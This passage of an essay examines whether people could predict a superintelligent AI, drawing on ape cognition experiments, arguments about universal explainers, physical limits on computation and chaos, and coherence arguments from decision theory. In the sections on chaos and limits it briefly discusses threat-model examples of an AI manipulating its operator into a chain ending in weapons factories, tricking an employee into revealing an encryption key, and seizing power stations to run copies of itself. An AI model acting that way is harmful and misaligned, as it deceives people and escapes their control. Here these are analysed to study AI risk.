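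Chimpanzees can foresee some human actions. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed short films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in an ape costume hits a man and then hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The attacker runs away while the man is fetching a stick. When the man returns, he walks down the middle, so his movements don't show which haystack he will hit. An ape that expects him to act on what he last saw should look first at the haystack where he saw the attacker hide, even though the ape has seen the attacker leave.

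In one film, a man wrongly believes that a costumed figure is hiding in one of two haystacks. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at that one. In a second film, the figure hides a stone under one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man wrongly believed the stone to be. Guessing would give about half in each case. The effect is modest, and when the same apes watched the first film again, the split was 19 to 12, which could easily be chance.

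The apes may not have been thinking about the man's beliefs. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, points out that they could have followed a simple rule, that people search for things where they last saw them. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, raises a similar doubt about newer experiments, rejecting a claim that bonobos point more often to help a person who does not know where food is and arguing that the bonobos could have learned in earlier trials when pointing was unnecessary. This dispute is about how apes think, but the simple rule is good enough for predicting what people will do, since they usually do search for things where they last saw them.

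According to *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, other experiments have found that chimpanzees adjust their behaviour to what others can see and hear, and respond differently to a partner who won't do something than to one who can't.

Even insects can predict something about us. In the discussion with his colleagues, Finney added lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches to his example of the butterfly that flees large animals. These insects have lived alongside people for a very long time, often to our detriment, without understanding us at all. Finney thought we should judge an insect's model of the world at the level of detail the insect tries to capture, and by that standard the model does quite well.

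This reply is weak because an instinct works only in the kind of situation that shaped it. Ants will carry spilled sugar home even when somebody has mixed it with poison. They are good at finding food that people drop but very bad at predicting what people will do to get rid of them. Insects also acquired their instincts through many deaths over generations, while people may not get many chances to learn from fatal mistakes about superintelligence.

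Animals are therefore in the opposite position to a casual player watching a chess engine, who can predict the result but not the moves. A chimpanzee may be able to tell where its keeper is about to reach, but not that he is preparing to send it to another zoo. Chimpanzees can foresee some of what people will do, but they largely cannot foresee the human decisions that matter most to them.

### Two changes that may happen only once

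Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the long-term future, thinks the comparison with chimpanzees misrepresents how humans came to differ from them. He argues that two of the differences were changes from nothing to something, and that such a change can happen only once.

Symbolic language lets people represent complex ideas, pass them on and improve them. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas people can calculate where the planets will be centuries from now. Vinding argues that a superintelligence could make these calculations slightly more accurate, but that this would be a much smaller step than going from no physics to the physics we have. He makes the same point about biology, where evolution by natural selection has already been discovered and he expects later refinements to matter less than that discovery.

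The other is technology that accumulates. Some animals use sticks and stones as tools, but Vinding says only people build on the inventions of their ancestors. A chimpanzee gets its energy from food and keeps its knowledge in its head, while people collect hundreds of quintillions of joules a year and store their knowledge in books and computers. A superintelligence could collect more energy and store more knowledge, but Vinding regards this as an extension of what people already do.

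He adds that neither change came mainly from bigger or better brains. Early humans could presumably have learned algebra, but nobody around them knew it. People developed science over thousands of years by teaching each other and building instruments, such as telescopes, that led to more knowledge. The human brain matters mainly because it is good at learning from other people.

If Vinding is right, we would not stand to superintelligence as chimpanzees stand to us. Unlike chimpanzees, we have general theories of matter, computation, growth and competition, and he thinks these apply to future minds too.

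### What experiments show about the gap

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations of human intelligence in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The first is that humans are cleverer in general, in which case even young children should do better than apes at every kind of task. The second is that humans are specially equipped to learn from each other, in which case children who have not yet been to school should do better mainly at social tasks.

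The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical tasks right, though chimpanzees did better on some, such as adding quantities. On the social tasks, children scored about 74% and the apes scored between 33% and 36%.

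These results support Vinding's claim about culture, but there are two reasons for caution. A human experimenter tested every participant, so the apes, unlike the children, had to read the signals of another species. The tests may also not be sensitive enough to measure general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 monkeys, which did about as well as apes.

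Vinding also says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, which would show that they are not below us on every scale. The claim comes from a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa. Five numerals appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second before blank squares covered them, and participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. When Silberberg and Kearns in 2009, and Cook and Wilson in 2010, gave people extensive practice, those people did at least as well as Ayumu, so the experiment does not show that chimpanzees have better working memory.

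Some chimpanzees may still be faster at related tasks. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, participants touched four visible numerals in order, a task that measures speed rather than memory. Ayumu and another chimpanzee took about 0.7 seconds to respond, while people, who again had not practised, took between 1 and 1.5 seconds. Two other chimpanzees performed much like the people.

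*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) also casts doubt on Vinding's claim that only people build on earlier inventions. The researchers gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. None solved the puzzle in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill after watching it at least nine times, though another watched 406 times and never learned it.

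So chimpanzees can learn a skill that they failed to invent, which is one requirement for cumulative culture. They seem much less inclined to improve on what they have. In an experiment in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees who knew a slow way to get a reward saw another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient.

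Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for over 30 years, argued that some of their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey developed in stages. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes his argument seriously but notes that researchers have inferred these stages from differences between groups and have not observed them.

If chimpanzees have even a little accumulated culture, humans went from a little to a lot, and a similar increase can happen again. AI systems might be well placed to repeat it, because a company can take minutes to copy everything a trained model has learned, while a human teacher needs years to pass on what she knows and some of it dies with her. If culture did more than brains to put us ahead of chimpanzees, machines that share knowledge this quickly could get far ahead of us without being much cleverer individually. But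 this would be a gap in knowledge, which teaching can narrow if the learner is able to understand what is taught.

### How much room there is above us

The second premise also depends on how far AI could surpass us. Vinding criticises a popular picture in which a scale of intelligence puts chimpanzees at 60, an average person at 98, Einstein at 100 and a future AI in the hundreds. He compares it with chess ratings. A beginner starts around 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3,600. The best human is about 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfection. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

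By these figures, a strong amateur rated 2,100 is about as far below the best human as the best human is below perfect play. Amateurs at that level can follow much of a champion's reasoning when somebody explains it, so we might expect champions to follow much of what a perfect player does. Four grandmasters did learn new ideas from AlphaZero.

But chess ratings make differences between the strongest players look small. Near-perfect players mostly draw with each other, so their ratings stay close together even if one of them understands the game much better. Designing medicines and running a company have no obvious equivalent of perfect play, so there may be much more room to surpass the best people. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game that does not represent all abilities. His example shows that human ability can vary widely, but it does not show that there is little room to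 surpass the best people.

### Universality

We might be able to understand even an AI that exceeds us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, if understanding depends on passing a threshold. Hanson argued this in reply to Vinge's remark that we might find superhuman minds as incomprehensible as goldfish find us. In the passage Vinding quotes, Hanson says that a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish apparently cannot think abstractly, whereas people can and have also developed computer science, psychology and the study of animal behaviour.

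The physicist David Deutsch develops the idea of a threshold in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from the fact that any ordinary computer, however slow, can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. A desktop machine from the 1990s could in principle run a modern chatbot, though its user might wait hours or days for each word.

Deutsch argues that something similar is true of explanations. People explain things by guessing, criticising their guesses and keeping the ones that survive. He thinks any being that can do this can explain anything that has an explanation, so he calls people "universal explainers". On this view, a superintelligence would differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can increase our own with computers. If we could never explain something about a superintelligence, however long we tried, the world would contain something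 inexplicable, and Deutsch considers believing that no better than believing in magic.

Damien Sullivan, a member of the Extropians list, noticed that people often say AI is possible because the brain is a kind of computer, and every general-purpose computer can run the same programs. But some of them then describe a superintelligence as if it could do something that no such computer can. Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, agreed with Sullivan and thought that "given enough of us and enough time", people could understand almost anything important. The number of people matters because people already understand some things only as a group. Sullivan had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet teams of engineers can build one and explain any part of it.

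Hanson admitted that the apparent generality of human thought had "seduced" him. Deutsch's step from computing to explaining is also a conjecture, because the theory of computation shows only that a person can follow a program's steps, not that they will understand them. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every instruction in a chess program and play brilliantly without knowing why any of the moves were good.

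Even if universality is true, it may not help a forecaster. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years to check that many. If the only way to understand a superintelligence's decision were to retrace its reasoning, we would finish long after the decision had taken effect.

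Understanding usually requires much less than this. A grandmaster can see why a sacrifice wins without checking billions of positions, because an idea such as "the king has no defenders" covers most of them. But a short explanation may not always exist. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In some, one side can force checkmate, but only after more than 500 moves. Anyone can confirm that the moves work, yet strong players can find no plan in long stretches of them. There may be an idea that explains these moves, but nobody has found one. If much of a superintelligence's reasoning were like this, we could check its results without understanding how it reached them.

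Another reply is that a mind cannot tell when it lacks a concept. A chimpanzee does not notice that it has no concept of a prime number. If there were ideas we could never form, the world might seem just as explicable to us as it does now, so our sense that we can understand anything is weak evidence that we can. Deutsch argues from the nature of explanation, not from that sense. But his supporters cannot cite as evidence the fact that people have learned every concept they know of, since all of these concepts came from human minds.

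### What people in 1800 could have foreseen

Vinding also quotes Naam, who argued that *Homo sapiens* before symbolic reasoning could not have understood our lives at all, and that we are better placed to understand life 10 million years from now than they were to understand life a few tens of thousands of years ahead. Nobody can check the claim about 10 million years. The year 1800 is a better test, because educated people then already had mathematics, Newton's physics and the beginnings of economics, and we know what happened next.

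People living around 1800 could have made some good long-range predictions. An astronomer could have calculated roughly when the eclipses of our time would occur. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. In a book published in 1795, the philosopher Condorcet expected the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, insurance for old age and much longer lives. He knew nothing about germs or antibiotics, but he thought people would keep using knowledge to get things they wanted.

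But nobody in 1800 could have forecast radio, nuclear weapons or computer viruses, because they lacked the concepts. They could have guessed that people would burn more coal, but not that this would warm the planet. Some confident claims about limits were also wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, but within 30 years scientists were working it out from starlight.

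Condorcet's successes are easy to pick out now that we know what happened, so his record is weaker evidence than it seems that people can predict outcomes without predicting the steps that lead to them. His contemporary Malthus also reasoned from general principles, but his forecast about wages failed. To test the view fairly, we would need to collect a large sample of forecasts from the period, including forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

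People in 1800 had much the same brains as we do, so they failed to foresee later developments because of what they did not know. An engineer from 1800 who arrived in the present could learn to program a computer within a few years. The comparison with 1800 therefore does not show how well a forecaster can predict people who are more able than she is. Chimpanzees are less able than humans, but they also lack science and written records, so comparing them with us does not show how well a less able forecaster would do if she had them.

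Michael Lorrey suggested on the Extropians list that the singularity was only a horizon, which would recede as people became more capable. In the exchange between Finney and colleagues, Vinge replied that the "innate flexibility of the human mind" had been enough to cope with earlier changes in technology. He thought the next change would very likely be greater in kind, although people who had enhanced their own minds might cope with it easily.

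Speed is another difference. The technologies developed since 1800 arrived over more than two centuries, so people had time to learn about them. They discovered the dangers of radiation and leaded petrol slowly and after great harm, but they had time to respond. If AI systems made as many discoveries in ten years, people might be able to understand all of them and still not learn about the dangerous ones in time.

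### What would settle the matter

Researchers could test universality by trying to teach people things that only machines have discovered. They would give experts a fixed time to study a set of these discoveries, then ask them to apply the ideas to new problems. Repeating this with discoveries from more capable systems would show whether the share that experts can learn stays the same, falls gradually or collapses. The study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters was a small test of this kind.

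Researchers could also test prediction directly by having a weaker AI system forecast what a stronger one will do and what the outcome will be, then gradually widening the gap in ability. If forecasts of actions got worse while forecasts of outcomes stayed accurate, the comparison with chimpanzees would look misleading. If both kinds of forecast suddenly failed at some point, the comparison would look much more apt. The systems would probably have learned from much the same human writing, so the stronger one might be unusually easy for the weaker one to predict. Experiments with existing systems also couldn't show what happens when the gap is wider than any between them.

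No such test can refute universality if the claim sets no time limit. When an expert fails to learn an idea in a month, defenders of universality can always reply that she needed a year, or a thousand years. A forecaster needs a claim with a deadline. One example is that people can understand what a system is planning before it acts, which researchers could refute if it were false.

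## How much physics and computation rule out

Even if we could never understand a superintelligence, we could still know some things it will not do. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, wrote that physics constrains intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". How much we can predict from such a constraint depends on how close AI systems will come to it, because a limit far beyond anything a system would otherwise do does not affect its behaviour.

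### Energy

Computers have to give off heat when they erase information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The basic laws of motion never destroy information, so a bit that disappears from a computer's memory has to go somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, it warms them.

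At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a machine using all of that energy at 300 kelvins could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A colder machine would use less energy per bit, but it would need an enormous surface because cold surfaces radiate heat very slowly. Sandberg calculated that the shell around the Sun that could erase the most bits would have a radius of 629 light-hours, so a signal would take 52 days to cross it.

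Today's chips are far from this limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Conventional chips cannot close most of this gap because a transistor needs extra energy to withstand random jolts from heat, a single addition switches many transistors, and charging the wires between them also uses energy. They estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023, but each four-bit operation would still use about 74,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit.

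Landauer's limit also applies only to erasure. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input, and the gate need not release any heat. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so its output loses information. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. Engineers have built small circuits on related principles. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost 24*kT* per junction, about 35 times Landauer's minimum at the adder's own temperature. Keeping such a circuit cold takes far more energy than the circuit itself loses.

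Reversible computers would still use some energy to erase information. Sandberg points out that correcting an error erases information, and that a machine cannot always undo what it learns from an unpredictable world. A superintelligence that observed and acted on its surroundings would therefore have to erase more than one that only did mathematics.

Electricity supply constrains AI systems much sooner than Landauer's limit does. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, assumes that AI hardware in real use performs 10¹² operations per joule and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second. On these figures, a gigawatt of hardware does as much computing as 100,000 brains. This estimate is very rough, because Sharma accepts that the brain figure could be ten times too high or too low, and *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation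 energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that each operation uses 10 to 100 times as much energy as Sharma assumes. But for any given chip, the available power still limits how many copies of a model an operator can run at a given speed.

Data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, so Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not holding AI back. This is true of the planet as a whole, but an AI company needs power at a particular site and may have to wait years for a power station or a cable.

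Almost all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, which helps anyone trying to find a secret data centre. A gigawatt data centre has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, whatever it is computing. Its owner could still disguise it as something else that gives off a lot of heat, such as a steelworks.

### Speed

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical system to change into a clearly different state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that the more energy the system has, the shorter this time can be. Lloyd uses their result to limit how fast a computer can run:

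operations per second ≤ 2*E* / π*ħ*

where *E* is the computer's average energy and *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram laptop that can use all the energy in its mass. By *E* = *mc*², this is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Such a laptop would resemble a nuclear explosion. Its memory would be at about a billion degrees, and even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take slightly more power than the Sun produces. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is about 2 × 10²³ times the peak speed that Sharma gives for Nvidia's 2026 AI chip, although the two figures count different kinds of operation. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd specifies that only energy above a system's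 lowest possible level counts towards its maximum speed. An ordinary chip is so much slower partly because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't available for computing.

Even this remote limit rules out one way of opening an encrypted file. Many companies protect their files with a 256-bit key, which has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. If Lloyd's laptop tried one key per operation, it would need about seven billion billion years to try them all, so we can be sure that no data centre will open a file this way. Other methods may still work. A quantum computer, for example, could search for the key in about 3 × 10³⁸ steps.

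### Communication

No signal can travel faster than light, so data takes time to move between the parts of a large computer. Ho and his colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 chip, which runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second.

The table shows the wait for a processor that completes a billion cycles a second, assuming signals travel at a tenth of the speed of light in the chip and at the speed of light elsewhere. The last column gives the time a brain cell firing 100 times a second would need to fire once for each processor cycle in the wait.

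| Size of the computer | Time for a signal to cross it | Processor cycles during the wait | Equivalent wait for a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, 1 cm across | 0.3 billionths of a second | 0.3 | 0.003 seconds |
| Planet, 12,000 km across | 0.04 seconds | 40 million | 4.6 days |
| Solar system out to Neptune, 9 billion km across | 8.3 hours | 30 trillion | 9,500 years |

The figures for the chip and the planet come from Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, about planet-sized computers. If a signal took four or five days to get from one side of your brain to the other, you could not use both sides to catch a ball. A planet-sized mind could slow down until its parts stayed in step, but it would then run at only about 25 cycles a second. Otherwise, its parts would have to work separately and compare results occasionally.

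Sandberg's 1999 paper points out that human brains already do something like this. If you trip, low-level systems move your feet before you think about it, and slower systems intervene when necessary. He suggests that a much larger mind could have many such levels, with the highest ones working very slowly.

Heat makes this problem worse. Sandberg calculates in his post that a ball of circuits producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and cooled only by radiation from its surface, would start to melt if its radius were more than 29 centimetres. Pumps and radiators allow larger machines, but they take up space, which lengthens the delays. Another way to reduce heat is to run reversible circuits slowly. In one of his examples, cutting their speed to 3% reduces their heat a thousandfold, so the machine's radius can be a thousand times larger. It would then do about 30 million times as much computing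 in total, but it would be less unified.

We can therefore predict that a very large mind will have semi-independent parts, unless it thinks very slowly. Signal delay also limits much smaller systems. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so an AI on Earth cannot steer a robot on Mars around a falling rock. It has to give the robot some ability to decide for itself. But we cannot tell from the delay whether the parts of a large mind will cooperate.

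### Foresight

A superintelligence would also be unable to predict some events, however much computing power it had. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in our knowledge of the present grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the location are more accurate.

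AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts chess, where players can still improve a great deal, with pinball. Nobody can plan the next pinball shot if the ball bounces more than a few times first, because each bounce off a round bumper magnifies any error in the ball's path.

Suppose that each bounce multiplies the error by five. After *n* bounces, the error is

starting error × 5ⁿ

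A player who knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, will be wrong by 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 centimetres, after twelve bounces. That is almost the width of the ball, so she can no longer tell which side of the next bumper it will hit. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would let her predict only about four more bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how precisely any instrument can measure the ball.

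This rules out some of the plans people attribute to superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something to its operator that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. If the chain passes through anything chaotic, no intelligence could work out in advance what to say.

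The main reply is that an agent can often get what it wants without long-range predictions. In the LessWrong comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader points out that good pinball players keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. AI Impacts says an AI could beat a human at pinball in the same way. People also cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs.

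An agent can also correct its course. Suppose a machine can measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to at most half a millimetre before each correction, so the machine can guide the ball indefinitely. Another LessWrong reader argues that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push has large effects. Others reply that the steering works only while it continues, and that an opponent who reacts quickly can undo it.

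We can therefore predict that an AI trying to keep control of a chaotic system will need sensors and some way to act nearby, and that it will need to use them often. If somebody cuts the connection, its control will fade. Light delay also limits its control, because a correction that arrives after the next three bounces is useless.

How much chaos protects people from manipulation is less clear. AI Impacts reports that in brain cells that behave chaotically, errors typically grow severalfold in about a second or less. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain might soon behave differently from the original, so an AI could not reliably find the remark that works on that person by testing a thousand on the copy. But brain cells do not always behave chaotically, and nobody knows how much the chaos affects people's decisions. A swindler also doesn't need a copy of anyone's brain if he knows that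 a story works on one person in fifty and can tell it to a thousand people.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding the patterns. But in more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have used these limits to argue that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people in long-term work such as running a company. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive abilities than chief executives and members of parliament, and infer that intelligence matters less over long periods. AI Impacts replies that working out good rules of thumb is difficult, so a more intelligent system should still have some advantage. Sotala adds in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial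 Superintelligence?* that a limit on prediction does not mean that humans are close to it. The limit on predicting the weather, for example, was the same a century ago, when forecasts were far worse.

### Difficulty

Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. These problems can be solved in principle but may take too long, unlike the halting problem, which no general method can solve.

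Suppose a delivery van has to visit 60 addresses and return to the first. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, and one more address would multiply this number by 60. Lloyd's laptop, comparing one route per operation, would need about 4 × 10²¹ years to find the shortest. Most computer scientists think that no method can quickly solve every problem of this type, although nobody has proved it.

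Delivery companies can still plan good routes, because ordinary software can usually find one within a few per cent of the shortest. Researchers have even found the shortest route through 85,900 points by eliminating most of the possibilities. The suspected limit applies to methods that are fast and exact in every case. It doesn't rule out fast methods that work in most cases, or that give a good answer instead of the best one.

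The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this reply to people who think complexity will keep AI weak, and he adds that a small advantage can be enough to win. For example, an investor with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead after 10,000 independent bets of the same size. Similarly, an AI that is slightly better than its competitors could take most of a market without finding the best solution to any problem.

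Approximate solutions are good enough for choosing routes and investments, but they don't help with every problem. Someone who has 255 of the 256 bits of a key right, but doesn't know which one is wrong, still can't read the file until she finds it. If no shortcut exists for breaking a well-designed code, even a superintelligence couldn't break it directly. We can therefore use computational complexity to argue that some codes will withstand direct attack, but not that an AI will be bad at business, science or war.

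### Energy industries and experiments

Sanders, who argued that superhuman chess looks fairly familiar, expects a superintelligence's energy industry to look fairly familiar too. The superintelligence would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon (through the tides) and move it to where it was needed, probably as fuel or electricity. If large power stations are cheaper to run than small ones, it would probably build a branching network like our grids and pipelines. Sanders suspects that whatever it built would be something people had at least considered.

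Engineers can already calculate how much better some of this equipment could get. A power station that makes steam at temperature *T*ₕ and releases waste heat at temperature *T*c can turn at most

1 − *T*c / *T*ₕ

of its heat into useful work. With steam at 900 kelvins and a river at 300, the maximum is 67%. Sunlight averages about 250 watts per square metre over the year in a sunny place, so a solar farm needs at least 4 square kilometres to supply a steady gigawatt. Panels that convert 20% of sunlight need 20 square kilometres. A superintelligence could therefore reduce the area to a fifth at most, whereas it could improve on the energy use of today's logic gates by a factor of thousands or millions.

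Sanders makes a good case for the next few decades, if no new physics changes the list of energy sources. But he describes only the type of equipment. A superintelligence might put familiar solar panels on rooftops or on all the world's farmland, and that choice would matter far more to us than the design of the panels.

New equipment also takes time to test and build. Sanders would expect an AI asked to design a fusion power station to start from known designs, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve them. Suppose people would spend two years thinking about such a project and eight years on experiments and construction. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about 18 hours but still need the eight years, so the whole project would take only 20% less time.

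A cleverer AI might also shorten the eight years by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once or replacing some with simulations. But running trials at the same time does not make any of them shorter. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to wait five years unless some earlier sign is reliable enough.

The same delay slows learning. Sotala describes a 1992 study by James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real expertise, while parole officers and stockbrokers do not. One reason is that forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. An AI that decides whom to release from prison may have to wait years to learn how well it chose, although it could study old records in the meantime. Delays are much shorter for tasks done entirely on computers, such as writing software or looking for security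 flaws, so we should expect faster progress there than in medicine or construction.

### Which limits matter soon

The limits from fundamental physics are the most certain, but most of them are too remote to affect AI systems in the next few decades. Limits that already affect engineers are more useful for forecasting.

| Limit | How close present technology is | Something it excludes |
|---|---|---|
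| Heat from erasing bits | Logic gates use at least 35,000 times the minimum | Almost nothing of near-term interest |
| Speed of computation | About 10²³ times too slow, even for ordinary matter | Trying every 256-bit key in turn |
| Light delay | Chip designers already have to allow for it | Steering a robot on Mars from Earth in real time |
| Chaos | Detailed weather forecasts already fail after about ten days | Arranging next year's weather with one action today |
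| Energy supply | Solar farms need about five times the minimum area | Running a gigawatt data centre on one square kilometre of sunlight |
| Time for experiments | Many projects already spend most of their time waiting | Observing a drug's five-year effects in a week |

Complexity belongs in both groups. It already protects well-designed codes unless somebody finds a shortcut, but it hardly restricts tasks where a good approximate answer is enough.

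Even when a limit applies today, we cannot predict from it alone what an AI will do instead. Suppose an AI wants to read a file protected by a 256-bit key. It cannot try every key, but it could trick an employee into revealing the right one, look for a mistake in the software, ask the owner for permission or give up. All four are physically possible, so we would need to know something about the AI's goals to predict which it will choose.

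Limits are much more informative when we know part of the goal. If we know that an AI wants to run a million copies of itself, each doing as much computing as a human brain, Sharma's figures imply that it will need about ten gigawatts. We could then expect it to buy electricity, build power stations or take over somebody else's. Its choice would depend on the price of electricity and the consequences of stealing it.

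## Whether AI systems behave as economics and game theory predict

An economist would predict whether an AI that needs ten gigawatts will buy or steal electricity by treating the AI as an expected-utility maximiser. Naudé points out in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that economists use this idealised agent as a model of people, while AI researchers use it as a design goal. The economist can infer the AI's preferences from its past choices, but past choices are a good guide to new ones only if the AI's preferences are consistent.

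### The argument from money pumps

Suppose an AI agent that books hotels prefers room A to room B because A is quieter, B to C because B is bigger, and C to A because C is nearer the beach. It will pay £1 to swap any room for one it prefers. The agent starts with room C. A seller offers it B for £1, then A for another £1, then C for a third. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with C again, having spent £3. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the seller can repeat the trades until the agent has no money left.

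Many writers on AI safety have drawn a general conclusion from cases like this:

1. An agent that is not an expected-utility maximiser can lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not let this happen.
3. So a sufficiently advanced agent will behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

If this argument works, we already know something important about how a superintelligence will make decisions, whoever builds it.

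### What the theorems assume

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
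- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem, including this one, supports the first step of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not show that an agent loses anything by breaking the conditions. Money pumps are meant to show this, but they depend on further assumptions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the four conditions as requirements of rationality in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), though his case for continuity is weaker than his case for the others. According to Thornley, Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three conditions.

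Thornley thinks a sensible agent could violate completeness. A graduate might have two job offers, one in Lisbon for £40,000 and one in Oslo, and not prefer either. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 from Lisbon would make her prefer Lisbon. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

In a money pump for completeness, the graduate gives up the Lisbon job for the Oslo job, and then gives up the Oslo job for the Lisbon job at £39,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost £1,000. Thornley replies that she can protect herself by following a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can keep its preferential gaps without ever being exploited in this way.

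Critics answer that, in practice, the rule removes the gap in the graduate's preferences. Once she has turned down Lisbon at £40,000, she acts exactly as if she prefers Oslo to Lisbon at £39,000. This is a fair point about her later choices, but the rule does not determine which job she will choose first, which a forecaster would also like to know. The rule also requires remembering past choices. If a company runs thousands of copies of a language model that share no memories, one copy could accept the first swap and another the second.

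### Whether anyone would exploit an AI

An agent can have inconsistent preferences for years without losing money. To exploit the hotel agent, someone has to notice the cycle, control all three rooms and want to take advantage.

Company boards have the same weakness. Suppose three directors rank three plans differently, one as X, Y, Z, another as Y, Z, X, and the third as Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards have long voted this way, yet rivals rarely make much money by exploiting such cycles. Consistent preferences would not protect a board from liars or better-informed competitors either.

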